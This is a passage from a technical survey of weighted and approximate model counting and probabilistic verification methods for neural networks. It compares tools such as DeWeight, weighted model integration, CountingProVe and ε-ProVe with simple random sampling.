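All the counts so far treat every input as equally likely, which can be very misleading, as the gap between real digits and all possible images in the trojan experiments showed. Weighted model counting instead gives each satisfying assignment a weight and adds up the weights. If an input's weight is its probability, the total weight of the violating inputs is the probability of a violation.

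Handling weights takes extra work for a counter but not for random sampling. A tester who can draw inputs from the distribution D samples from it directly, and the 18/p rule holds for any D.

### Turning weights into extra variables

*Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (Dudek, Fried and Meel, 2020) handles weights without changing the counter. Its tool, DeWeight, gives each input bit its own probability of being 1 and treats the bits as independent. It then adds variables to the formula so that likely inputs have more satisfying assignments than unlikely ones, and runs ApproxMC on the result.

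Suppose the bit x is 1 with probability 2/3. DeWeight adds one variable a and the clause "x or a". If x is 1, a can be 0 or 1, which gives two assignments. If x is 0, a has to be 1, which gives one. Two of the three assignments have x = 1, matching the probability.

The toy policy has four binary inputs and violates its specification whenever at least two of them are 1, which happens for 11 of the 16 possible inputs, or 69%. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 2/3, an input with j ones corresponds to 2ʲ of 3⁴ = 81 equally likely assignments. The violating inputs then account for 6 × 4 + 4 × 8 + 1 × 16 = 72 assignments, so the violation rate rises to 89%.

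For a general probability k/q, DeWeight needs a formula over the new variables with exactly k solutions when x is 1, and another with q − k solutions when x is 0. It builds them as "chain formulas" from the binary digits of the number. Each digit 1 joins the next variable with "or", each 0 joins it with "and", and the chain stops at the last 1. For example, 10 is 1010 in binary, which gives

a₁ or (a₂ and a₃)

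with a₄ left free. Eight of the 16 assignments have a₁ = 1, and two more have a₁ = 0 and a₂ = a₃ = 1, which makes ten.

The weighted count is the final count divided by the product of all the denominators q. Because this product is a known constant, the (ε,δ) guarantee also holds for the weighted count. But the counter must count over the new variables, unlike the helper variables inside the network's encoding, because the new ones encode the weights. With 100 pixels and a probability of 2/3, ApproxMC counts over 200 variables instead of 100. Probabilities with one decimal place need 2.44 new variables per pixel on average.

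An earlier method by Chakraborty and colleagues could only handle weights whose denominators are powers of two, so it had to round 2/3 to, say, 3/4. These rounding errors multiply, so an input with 66 zeros gets the weight (1/4)⁶⁶ instead of (1/3)⁶⁶. That is too low by a factor of 176 million, and the guarantee has to account for this error.

Dudek and colleagues tested both methods on the 1,056 formulas from Baluta and colleagues. They discarded the 126 with no solutions and allowed eight hours on one processor core for each of the remaining 930, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

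| Probability that an input bit is 1 | Solved by DeWeight | Solved with powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every bit | 622 | 489 |
| A random one-decimal value for each bit | 394 | 108 |

Two other weighted counters, GANAK and WISH, solved none of the instances. ApproxMC had counted 1,025 of the original 1,056 instances without weights, though it had 24 hours for each.

At least 834 of the 930 formulas are robustness formulas, and running the network on every input takes only seconds for each of them. For the trojan and fairness formulas, eight hours of sampling at ten million forward passes a second matches the guarantee when the violation rate is above about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

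When a specification has a precondition, a weighted count gives the probability that a random input meets the precondition and violates the specification. To get the violation rate among inputs that meet the precondition, we have to divide the count by the probability of meeting it. If both numbers are estimates within a factor of 1.8, their ratio can be off by a factor of 3.24. For "at most five pixels differ", the divisor is easy to calculate exactly, but a complicated precondition might need a second approximate count.

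The weights in these experiments test the method's speed and don't describe real images. Fitting them to data would help only a little, because weights that treat pixels as independent can reproduce how often each pixel is black but not the strokes that make a digit. Weighted counting can represent dependencies between variables and is a standard way to do calculations with Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on others. But this takes more variables and clauses, and DeWeight can handle few additional ones. Dudek and colleagues report that it works well only with up to about 100 counted variables before weighting, and with weights of up to about three decimal places.

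### From sums to integrals

Real-valued inputs need an integral in place of a sum. *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration* (Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck, 2015) introduced weighted model integration (WMI), which combines sums and integrals. WMI takes a formula Δ with Boolean variables and linear inequalities over real variables, and a weight function w, which is like a probability density but need not add up to 1.

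If we choose "true" or "false" for every Boolean variable and every inequality, the real points that fit these choices form a region with flat sides and no dents, called a convex polytope. Let μ stand for any consistent set of choices that makes Δ true. WMI integrates the weight over each polytope and adds the results:

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w_μ(x) dx

Here w_μ is the weight function that applies under the choices μ. The probability of an event Γ given Δ is then

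P(Γ | Δ) = WMI(Γ and Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w)

If Δ describes the network and the precondition, and Γ says that the output fails the postcondition, this is the violation rate.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, give an example with one Boolean variable A and two real variables x and y between 0 and 1. The formula requires x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. The weight is the product of two factors. One is x where x + y ≤ 1 and 1 elsewhere, and the other is y where A is false and 1 where it is true. There are three pieces:

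| A | Region | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| False | x + y ≤ 1 | xy | 1/24 |
| False | x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The sum is 13/24. Only the first piece has A true, so the probability of A is (1/6) / (13/24) = 4/13.

### A network, its inputs and its specification in one formula

Morettin and colleagues encode each ReLU unit as two conditions that must both hold. The first defines h as the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, and the second sets the output to h if h > 0 and to 0 otherwise. The specification adds linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. The weight function represents the input distribution, which in their experiments is a density estimation tree. The tree splits the input space into boxes using tests such as x ≤ 0.6 and assigns a constant density to each box.

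A minimal example has one input x between 0 and 1 and one unit with h = 2x − 1. Suppose the tree has learned a density of 1.5 up to x = 0.6 and 0.25 above it, so that 90% of inputs lie in the lower part. The specification says that the output must not exceed 0.1, which fails when x > 0.55. The tree's split divides the violations into two pieces:

- From 0.55 to 0.6, the integral is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.
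- From 0.6 to 1, it is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

The total density over all inputs is 1, so the violation rate is 17.5%. Under a uniform distribution it would be 45%.

The same language can describe decision trees, random forests and several models at once, which makes WMI very flexible. Morettin and colleagues use this on a simulated task of predicting whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year from their hours, hourly wage and years of experience. The classifier is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of eight units and about 90% accuracy. They used exact WMI to track several properties during training. When the training data contained lower wages for women, the network became more accurate and much less fair by one standard measure, even though gender was not among its inputs. When the data had no such bias, the network broke a basic rule on 20% of the input volume, where raising one of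 the inputs lowered the predicted income. (The text names the hourly wage as that input, but a figure caption names the hours worked.)

None of these findings needed exact integration. By the 18/p rule, 90 random draws are enough to estimate a 20% rate to within a factor of 1.8. The advantage of WMI here is that one tool can handle many properties.

### How long exact integration takes

Morettin and colleagues measured running times on a larger network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution, which a density estimation tree learned from separate data. For each of 100 test points, the verifier had to check whether the network changes its prediction on more than 10% of the probability mass within a perturbation radius r.

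The average time per point was 0.35 seconds at r = 0.01 and 10.3 seconds at r = 0.05. For larger radii, the time also depended strongly on the outcome:

| Radius r | No violations | Rate below 10% | Rate above 10% | Average over all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87 points, 16 seconds | 5 points, 3 minutes | 8 points, 10 minutes | 71 seconds |
| 0.15 | 80 points, 50 seconds | 12 points, 12 minutes | 8 points, 35 minutes | 5 minutes |
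| 0.2 | 72 points, 100 seconds | 16 points, 27 minutes | 12 points, 84 minutes | 16 minutes |

This verifier integrates exactly over continuous inputs, with no ε or δ and no hashing. Its results are therefore not evidence of how well an approximate counter would perform.

Sampling answers the question here much faster than exact integration. The 26,500 draws needed for a margin of one percentage point take a fraction of a second on a network this small and settle every case that isn't close to 10%. A yes/no verifier can prove that a point has no violations. Exact integration becomes more useful when violations exist but are very rare, because its running time depends on the number of pieces and not directly on the rate. At a million forward passes a second, 16 minutes of sampling measures any rate above about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to within a factor of 1.8. For lower rates, exact integration would be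 faster on this network, at least on average.

Such a small probability is unlikely to mean much under a learned distribution. If a tree is fitted to 10,000 examples, a region of the input space with a true probability of one in a million will almost certainly contain none of them, so the tree's density there is a guess. The integral is exact for the tree, but the tree may be wrong by a large factor in that region. Sampling from the tree has the same problem.

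### Why three inputs are already hard

The running time depends on the number of polytopes and the time needed to integrate over each one, and these grow for different reasons.

The number of polytopes depends on how many combinations of active and inactive units can occur. In the first hidden layer, each unit switches between active and inactive at a plane, and 32 planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 5,489 pieces. Later layers and the splits in the density tree cut these pieces further. With 32 or more inputs, the first layer alone could produce all 2³² combinations, over four billion. A larger radius includes more pieces, which explains most of the growth in the table.

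Morettin and colleagues reduce the number of case splits with bound propagation, a standard technique in network verification. They calculate a range for each unit's weighted sum over the allowed inputs. If the range is entirely positive or negative, the unit behaves linearly and needs no case split. At r = 0.01, this cut the average time from 7.9 seconds to 0.35 seconds, and at r = 0.1, from 276 seconds to 71 seconds.

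They also divide the problem into up to 16 parts, using random samples to choose where to divide, and stop as soon as the violations found so far exceed 10%. At r = 0.2, this reduced the average time for points above the threshold from 84 minutes to 46. When the rate is below 10%, the verifier can't stop early and has to integrate over everything. The same approach can check whether a network and a random forest agree, which most network verifiers can't do. But at r = 0.1, points where the two disagreed on more than 10% of the mass still took 51 minutes on average.

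How hard each integral is to compute depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Computing a polytope's volume exactly is NP-hard, and so is computing tight bounds that are guaranteed to hold. Morettin and colleagues used only three inputs for this reason and left faster integration to future work. *Probabilistic Inference with Algebraic Constraints*, by Zeng, Morettin and colleagues, characterizes which WMI problems can be solved efficiently, but the problems that come from verifying trained models fall outside the known tractable class.

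Randomized algorithms can estimate the volume of a single convex polytope to within a chosen factor in polynomial time. This helps with the integrals but doesn't reduce the number of polytopes, so analyzing high-dimensional networks requires a way to avoid visiting every polytope.

More recent work on WMI mostly has other aims. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make a network's predictions obey algebraic constraints, and compares integration tools on problems with three to five real variables. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) uses WMI to extend a method for solving logical formulas to real variables. *NeSyCat* (2026) shows that a general framework for combining logic with neural networks includes weighted counting and WMI as special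 cases, which clarifies the theory but doesn't make either method faster.

### Hashing with integers and real numbers

When the inputs are discrete, hashing avoids visiting every solution. *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) applies hashing to formulas over integers and reals, with different guarantees for each.

For example, suppose x must lie between 1 and 10, and some y between 1 and 10 must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 6. If x and y are integers, x can be 1 or 2, so the count is 2. If they are real numbers, x can be anything from 1 to 2.5, so the "count" is the length of that interval, 1.5.

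For bounded integers, the algorithm of Chistikov and colleagues writes each number in binary, adds random XORs over the bits and gives the formula to an SMT solver, with an (ε,δ) guarantee on the resulting count. To make a rough estimate more precise, it joins q copies of the formula, each with its own variables. If the original has C solutions, the joined formula has C^q, so an estimate of C^q that is off by a factor of 2 gives C to within a factor of the q-th root of 2. However, the solver must then handle a formula q times as long. Quantized networks meet the algorithm's assumptions because all their values are bounded integers, but Chistikov and colleagues applied it to small probabilistic programs instead.

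For real-valued inputs, the algorithm divides the input space into small cubes and counts those that contain at least one solution. Partly filled cubes cause an error, so the guarantee is additive. If all the violations occupy a volume of 10⁻¹² inside a single cube of volume 10⁻⁹, the estimated volume is a thousand times too large.

The proof also requires extremely small cubes when the formula has hidden variables, as a network's encoding does. With k inputs and m inequalities, the number of cubes along each side must be at least 2^(m+2k) × 2k²/γ, where γ is the allowed additive error as a share of the whole space. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and at least 300 inequalities, one for each ReLU unit, so each input would need more than 310 bits, or over 1,550 in total. Random sampling gives an additive guarantee using only forward passes, so this algorithm has no advantage for a network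 with real inputs.

### Hashing the pieces

Belle, Van den Broeck and Passerini (2015), in *Hashing-Based Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains*, get a relative guarantee for real variables by hashing the polytopes instead of the points. They replace every inequality with a true/false variable, so each satisfying assignment stands for one polytope and its weight is the integral over it. This turns weighted model integration (WMI) into weighted counting, so they can use an existing hashing algorithm with an (ε,δ) guarantee and compute integrals only for the assignments it visits.

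That algorithm requires a limit on the "tilt", the ratio between the largest and smallest weights of satisfying assignments. XORs spread the assignments evenly over the cells, but not the weight. If one assignment holds half the total weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that assignment lands in the chosen cell. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the limit on the tilt. Dudek and colleagues excluded a counter of this type from their experiments because the limit for their formulas would have to be at least 2⁶⁶.

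A ReLU network is likely to have the same problem, since the weights are now the volumes of its linear regions. If one region is half as wide as another in every direction, its volume is 32 times smaller with five inputs and 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller with 100. If the violation set barely overlaps a region, the volume of the overlap can be smaller still.

Many assignments also describe no region, such as one that makes x ≤ 3 true and x ≤ 5 false, which is impossible. Belle and colleagues reject these assignments as they come up and add clauses to exclude them. For 32 first-layer units and three inputs, at most 5,489 of the four billion combinations are possible, so almost every candidate the solver tries could be impossible unless it learns to rule them out in large groups.

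Belle and colleagues found their method much faster than exact weighted model integration and demonstrated it on complicated queries about a real-world dataset, which is a different task from verifying a network. The conference lists their paper as *Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Hashing*. According to the listing, they corrected the experimental results in January 2017 after finding a bug in their code, but their conclusions stayed the same.

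### When the formula is a list of regions

Like unweighted counting, WMI can be approximated in polynomial time with a relative-error guarantee if the formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (Abboud, Ceylan and Dimitrov, 2020) proves this for an algorithm called ApproxWMI. Each term describes one convex region, so the main task is to correct for overlaps between these regions.

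Suppose two terms cover the intervals from 0 to 5 and from 4 to 10. Their lengths add up to 11, but their union has length 10. If we pick a term with probability proportional to its length and a random point inside it, the point lies in the overlap with probability 2/11. Points in the overlap could have come from either term, so each counts as half, while other points count as one. The average count is 9/11 + 1/11 = 10/11, and multiplying it by 11 gives the correct length of 10. ApproxWMI estimates the overlap in a similar way, by testing each point against randomly chosen terms. Every point it draws satisfies the formula, so rare solutions don't slow it down.

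The proof assumes that the weight function is concave, meaning it never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. A uniform density qualifies, but a bell curve or a density tree with several levels doesn't. In the basic version, the weights of the Boolean variables must also be independent of the real variables.

We could write a network's violations in DNF, with one term for each linear region that contains any. The terms wouldn't overlap, so we could simply add up their volumes. But listing the terms is the step that makes exact WMI slow. The usual encoding avoids the list by describing the network one unit at a time. This produces a formula in conjunctive normal form, and Abboud and colleagues point out that approximating WMI is NP-hard for such formulas.

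Abboud and colleagues tested ApproxWMI on random DNF formulas with 100 to 1,000 variables, half of them real-valued. At ε = 0.35 and δ = 0.25, it finished all of them within 5,000 seconds. However, the proven guarantee may not hold for these runs. The program draws a random point from a region by taking a random walk inside it. The best proofs require a constant of about 10³⁰ in the number of steps, but the experiments followed the usual practice of using 10⁴.

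### Counting only the discrete inputs

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) allows real and floating-point variables in the formula but doesn't integrate over them. Its tool, pact, counts the distinct settings of chosen variables, each of which has a fixed number of bits, and treats the other variables as helpers. It uses the same approach as ApproxMC, with an SMT solver in place of the SAT solver, and provides an (ε,δ) guarantee.

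Shaw and Meel ran their tool for up to an hour on each of 3,119 formulas from a standard SMT collection. It solved 456 of them using XORs, but at most 40 using hash functions based on multiplication. The tool of Chistikov and colleagues solved 83. On 64 formulas with known counts, the average error with XORs was about 3%. Shaw and Meel had removed formulas for which the solver couldn't find a single solution within five seconds, so even formulas that are fairly easy to solve are often too hard to count. They don't report results for a neural network.

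Pact can be misleading if some of the network's inputs are continuous. Suppose a controller has two equally likely modes and one sensor reading between 0 and 1. The controller violates its specification when the reading is above 0.5 in one mode and above 0.999 in the other. If readings are uniformly distributed, the violation rate is about 25%. But pact would count both modes as violating, because each has some reading that causes a violation.

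The counter pact fits better if every input is digital and only the network's internal arithmetic uses real numbers. Eight sensor readings of eight bits each have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, too many to try one by one, but pact could count the violating ones without translating the network's multiplications into clauses. A formula over real numbers would still omit the rounding in the deployed network, while a floating-point formula could include it but would need more computation. With either formula, the solver would have to find violations of a full-precision network that also satisfy XOR constraints on the input bits, and at the usual settings it would have to do so thousands of times.

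## Can violations of ordinary real-valued networks be counted approximately?

A yes/no verifier can help count violations without translating the network into clauses. Marzari and colleagues use one to count the inputs on which an ordinary full-precision network breaks a specification, a problem they call #DNN-Verification. They propose an exact algorithm and a faster randomized one, CountingProVe.

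### Halving the box

The exact algorithm starts with the box of inputs that meet the precondition and runs a verifier on it twice, once to look for an input that violates the specification and once for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates it, the whole box is safe. If every input violates it, the whole box counts towards the total of violations. If the box contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and treats each half the same way.

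The one-input network from the previous section violates its specification whenever x is above 0.55. The first cut gives a safe half, from 0 to 0.5, and a mixed half. Three more cuts produce violating pieces from 0.75 to 1, from 0.625 to 0.75 and from 0.5625 to 0.625. These add up to 43.75% of the inputs, and only the piece from 0.5 to 0.5625 is still undecided. The true rate is 45%, but no cut lands exactly on 0.55, so the halving could go on forever. Marzari and colleagues therefore put the inputs on a grid, with steps of 0.001 in their main experiments.

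With one input, only one piece is undecided at each stage. With five inputs, the boundary between safe and violating inputs is a four-dimensional surface that can pass through around 1,000⁴ = 10¹² of the smallest boxes.

For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours. Even with two inputs, the count is far slower than running the network on every point of a grid with steps of 0.001, which has just over a million points and would take about a second.

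### Following one random path

CountingProVe avoids exploring the whole tree of boxes by following a single random path through it:

1. Try to count the violations in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If this works, go to step 5.
2. Draw random inputs from the box and keep the ones that violate the specification.
3. Choose an input variable, taking each in turn, and cut the box at the median of the violations along that variable. About half of the violations should now lie on each side.
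4. Pick a side at random, discard the other and return to step 1.
5. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations in the final box by 2ˢ and divide by the number of inputs in the original box. Then multiply by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety margin.

The pseudocode gives step 5 in an equivalent form, as the product of 2^(s−β), the violation rate in the final box, and the factors by which the cuts shrank the box. CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and returns the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

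In the one-input example, the violations lie between 0.55 and 1, so their median is 0.775. A cut there leaves violations covering 22.5% of all inputs on each side, and doubling either side gives the correct 45%. If a poor sample puts the cut at 0.7 instead, doubling the left side gives 30% and doubling the right side gives 60%, but the average of the two is still 45%.

Trying to count exactly on a large box wastes time, so the experiments first cut the box a fixed number of times, usually 45. If each cut roughly halves a five-input box, 45 cuts leave about 30 of its 10¹⁵ grid points. The verifier then adds very little, because running the network on those 30 points gives the same count.

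### Why the lower bound holds

The proof requires only that the estimate be correct on average. Wherever a cut falls, each violating input has a one-half chance of being on the side that CountingProVe keeps. Each cut therefore halves the expected number of violations, and multiplying by 2ˢ after s cuts restores it. With the safety margin, the average estimate is 2^(−β) p, where p is the true violation rate.

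Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its average divided by a. Setting a = p gives

Pr(estimate > p) ≤ 2^(−β) p / p = 2^(−β)

The smallest of t independent estimates exceeds p only if all of them do, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this probability is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The bound is valid wherever the cuts are placed, but badly placed cuts make it looser.

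ApproxMC can bound the error in both directions because its random XOR constraints limit the variance. But cutting a box in two tends to keep neighbouring violations on the same side, so the variance can be large, and Markov's inequality only limits the chance of a large overestimate. The estimate can still be far too low. For example, a path that ends in a box without violations gives an estimate of zero, even if there are violations elsewhere.

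### From a lower bound to an interval

To get an upper bound, CountingProVe runs again and counts the safe inputs instead. If at least 95% of inputs are safe, at most 5% are violations.

Marzari and colleagues state that the two bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), but they prove this only for each bound separately. Each can fail with probability up to 2^(−βt), so the guarantee for the pair is 1 − 2 × 2^(−βt). At their main settings this is 98.4% instead of the reported 99%, and reaching 99% would take 383 runs instead of 350. At their lowest setting it is 70% instead of the reported 85%. In practice this probably matters little, since Markov's inequality is very loose. The intervals contain the exact rate for all three two-input networks and for the ACAS Xu networks N4,9, N4,3 and N5,8.

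A more serious limitation is the width of the interval. With perfectly balanced cuts and a true violation rate of p, the lower bound is 2^(−β) p and the upper bound is 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − p), so the width is 1 − 2^(−β) for any p. At β = 0.02, that is 1.4 percentage points. If the true rate is one in a billion, the interval runs from about zero to 1.4% at best. CountingProVe therefore gives a confidence interval, not an (ε,δ) guarantee.

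Tightening the bounds takes a smaller β and more runs. If a network has no violations, the best upper bound that t runs can give is 1 − δ^(1/t), where δ = 2^(−βt). This equals the upper limit from t random draws that find no violations. CountingProVe therefore needs as many complete runs to rule out a given violation rate as sampling needs single forward passes.

Marzari and colleagues' results for φ3, another ACAS Xu property, fit this calculation. They list five networks that satisfy φ3, with upper bounds from 2.26% to 2.88%, each computed in about three and a half hours. With 350 draws and no violations, the limit would have been 1.38%.

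### Four hours or a fraction of a second

The last column of the table gives the number of random draws that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an interval of the same width at 99% confidence.

| Networks | Exact count | CountingProVe | Width in percentage points | Random draws for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with two inputs | 196 to 234 minutes | 34 to 45 minutes | 2.9 to 3.4 | 9,300 to 12,700 |
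| Three with five inputs | Unfinished after 24 hours | 121 to 124 minutes | 3.6 to 4.8 | 4,600 to 8,000 |
| One with ten inputs | Unfinished after 24 hours | 300 minutes | 3.0 | 11,900 |
| 34 ACAS Xu networks, φ2 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 213 to 251 minutes | 2.3 to 4.6 | 5,100 to 19,900 |

Sampling needs about 11,800 forward passes to produce an interval three percentage points wide, which takes roughly a hundredth of a second at a million passes per second. CountingProVe took about four hours per ACAS Xu network. Marzari and colleagues point out that its 350 runs could be done in parallel, but sampling parallelizes just as well.

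CountingProVe draws samples that would give a much better estimate than its final interval, but it doesn't use them for that. On ACAS Xu, it uses 3 million samples to find the median for each cut. The first 3 million come from the whole input box, so the share of violations among them is within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate at 99% confidence. The final interval is about 15 times wider than that.

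The same group later published sampling results for most of these networks in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). They drew a million random inputs per network, which took about half a second. The estimated violation rates were 0.15% for N4,9 and 1.44% for N4,3, both within about 0.01 percentage points of the exact rates. For N5,8, sampling gave 2.26%, compared with an exact rate of 2.20%. That difference is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and the two calculations may have used slightly different input ranges. The difference is still far too small to change the order of the three networks.

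CountingProVe's lower bounds are better than you would expect from the widths of its intervals. For most of the ACAS Xu networks, the lower bound is more than three quarters of the sampled violation rate. Nearly all the width comes from the upper bound, because about 98% of inputs are safe and a 1.4% margin on those is about 1.4 percentage points of all inputs.

A lower bound with a small relative error would be most valuable for rare violations, but that is where the median step fails. At a rate of one in a billion, 3 million draws have only a 0.3% chance of including a violation. CountingProVe then has to cut at random, most paths end in boxes without violations, and the smallest of 350 estimates is almost certain to be zero. It returned 0% to 2.50% for N3,2, which violates φ2, and 0% to 2.54% for N3,3, which a verifier proved free of violations in only 74 seconds.

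### Finding out where the violations are

The best argument for still splitting input boxes is that a sampled rate doesn't show where the violations are. Engineers need to know those regions if they want to retrain a policy or override it in dangerous situations. ε-ProVe, a tool that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced alongside their sampling results, lists boxes of safe inputs and can list boxes of violating inputs in the same way.

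ε-ProVe first adds an output unit whose value is at least zero exactly when the network meets the specification. Then it draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all the outputs are at least zero, it labels the box safe, and if all are negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each part. If a box is still mixed after 18 cuts, it stops cutting and leaves the box out of the list. ε-ProVe is much faster than the exact algorithm because it doesn't use a verifier.

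The guarantee comes from a result on tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. It applies the rule for clean samples to each box separately: after n safe draws, at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. With R = 99.5% and 3,500 draws, a single test goes wrong with probability at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The paper aims for 99.9% confidence in all the boxes together and calculates the sample size from the number of boxes that ε-ProVe returns. Strictly, it should count every box tested, since each test could mislabel one, but 3,500 draws are enough for about 41,000 tests.

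A "safe" box may contain violations in up to 0.5% of its volume. To check this, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes for one two-input network and found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. They compare these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but the limit for R = 99.5% is 0.5%. ε-ProVe can miss every violation when the violation rate is low. If a network fails on 0.02% of its inputs, there is about a 50% chance that the first 3,500 draws are all safe, in which case the tool returns the entire input space as one safe box.

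A theorem also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe region the boxes cover. Let w be the smallest side length that ε-ProVe allows, as a share of each input's range (the ε in its name). If the safe region splits into boxes whose sides are all at least kw, the tool finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of the region, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem requires k to be at least 3 and 1 − R to be smaller than w^d. The ACAS Xu experiments used R = 99.5% and five inputs, so w has to be above 0.346. A side of 3w would then be longer than the whole range, so no such box exists and the theorem does not guarantee any coverage. Meeting the condition on R with w = 0.05 would take tens of millions of draws per box.

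In practice, ε-ProVe's safe boxes cover most of the safe inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, it found between 601 and 2,875 boxes in 4 to 28 seconds. For N2,1, the boxes cover 97.47% of the inputs, and the safe share estimated by sampling is 99.25%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, the corresponding figures are 64.72% and 67.59%. The boxes are useful for locating safe inputs but give a poor estimate of the violation rate. For N2,1, 2.53% of the inputs lie outside the boxes, more than three times the sampled violation rate of 0.75%.

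### Do the regions make better policies?

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the regions to speed up a shield, a separate program that checks a policy's actions and replaces dangerous ones. They trained policies to steer an agent around obstacles and selected the five best. None of these collided in 100 random trials, which only rules out collision rates above about 3%. A verifier found unsafe inputs for all five, and their collision rates without a shield were between 0.21% and 0.62%.

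A shield prevented every collision, but it made the policies 31 to 40 times slower because it checked each decision. Corsi and colleagues therefore ran ε-ProVe to divide the inputs into safe and unsafe boxes, and switched the shield on only in the unsafe ones. Since a box that ε-ProVe labels safe may contain violations, they checked each safe box with the verifier Marabou and moved any that failed to the unsafe list. They merged the roughly 60,000 unsafe boxes into larger groups to speed up lookups. The shield was then active 29% to 45% of the time, and the slowdown fell to 13 to 22 times.

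Finding the boxes took four to eight minutes per policy, and checking them took about two hours on a cluster. Only the checking provides the formal safety guarantee. In another navigation task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time, so safety there depends on ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use the boxes to correct a robot's speed and direction. They look for unsafe regions around states that led to collisions in training, remove these regions from the set of allowed states, and add a controller that keeps the robot inside the remaining set. They report no safety violations in simulation or on a real robot. Their argument that errors are harmless assumes that the method only mistakes safe states for unsafe ones. But ε-ProVe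 labels a box unsafe only if every sampled input is a violation. If boxes containing both safe and unsafe inputs stay in the allowed set, the method treats some unsafe states as safe.

Thousands of small boxes are also awkward to work with. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduce RF-ProVe, which finds fewer and larger ones. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 random inputs, takes the boxes in which every training input has the output of interest, and keeps those that pass a second round of sampling. On an aerospace control task called DubinsRejoin, the three methods compared as follows:

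| Method | Boxes | Share of the target region covered | Incorrect share of the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP, which proves its boxes correct | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

ε-ProVe ran out of memory before reaching the 90% target. RF-ProVe's confidence level has the same flaw as CountingProVe's, though. It draws about 1,400 inputs per box, enough for 99.9% confidence in one box but not in all 136 at once, where the chance of at least one bad box could be 13.6%. About 3,400 draws per box would be enough for 32,000 boxes.

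The clearest evidence that regions help comes from training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark states from which a fixed controller will stay safe forever. A marked state violates the specification if it is already unsafe or if the next state falls outside the marked set. The method uses decision trees to find boxes of such violations, retrains the network on states from those boxes, and then checks the result with a formal verifier.

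Clement and colleagues compared this with retraining on violations found by uniform sampling. For a pendulum with two state variables, the boxes reduced the average number of training steps from 1,934 to 1,563. For a robot arm with six state variables, uniform sampling failed to produce a verified network within 5,000 steps, while training with the boxes succeeded after 2,129 on average. The comparison equalizes training steps but not forward passes, and finding the boxes takes extra passes, so part of the advantage may come from drawing more samples. The boxes come from labelled random samples, without counting or logical analysis of the network. Sampling did better here once it was concentrated in regions already known to contain violations.

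## Do methods that give certain bounds do better?

ε-ProVe can label a box safe even though it contains violations, because it only samples the box. The alternative is to calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the box. If these limits are tight enough, they prove that the whole box is safe or that all of it violates the specification, with no chance of error from sampling.

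### Bounding the output over a box

Suppose a network has two inputs x and y between 0 and 1, two hidden units a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y), and the output a − b. The specification requires an output of at least 0.4. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the true violation rate is 22%.

Bound propagation carries limits on the inputs through the network, layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. In the box where x and y both lie between 0.25 and 0.5, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.25, so the output is at least 0.25. This bound is too low to prove the box safe. The lowest output in the box is 0.5, because no single input gives both the lowest a and the highest b.

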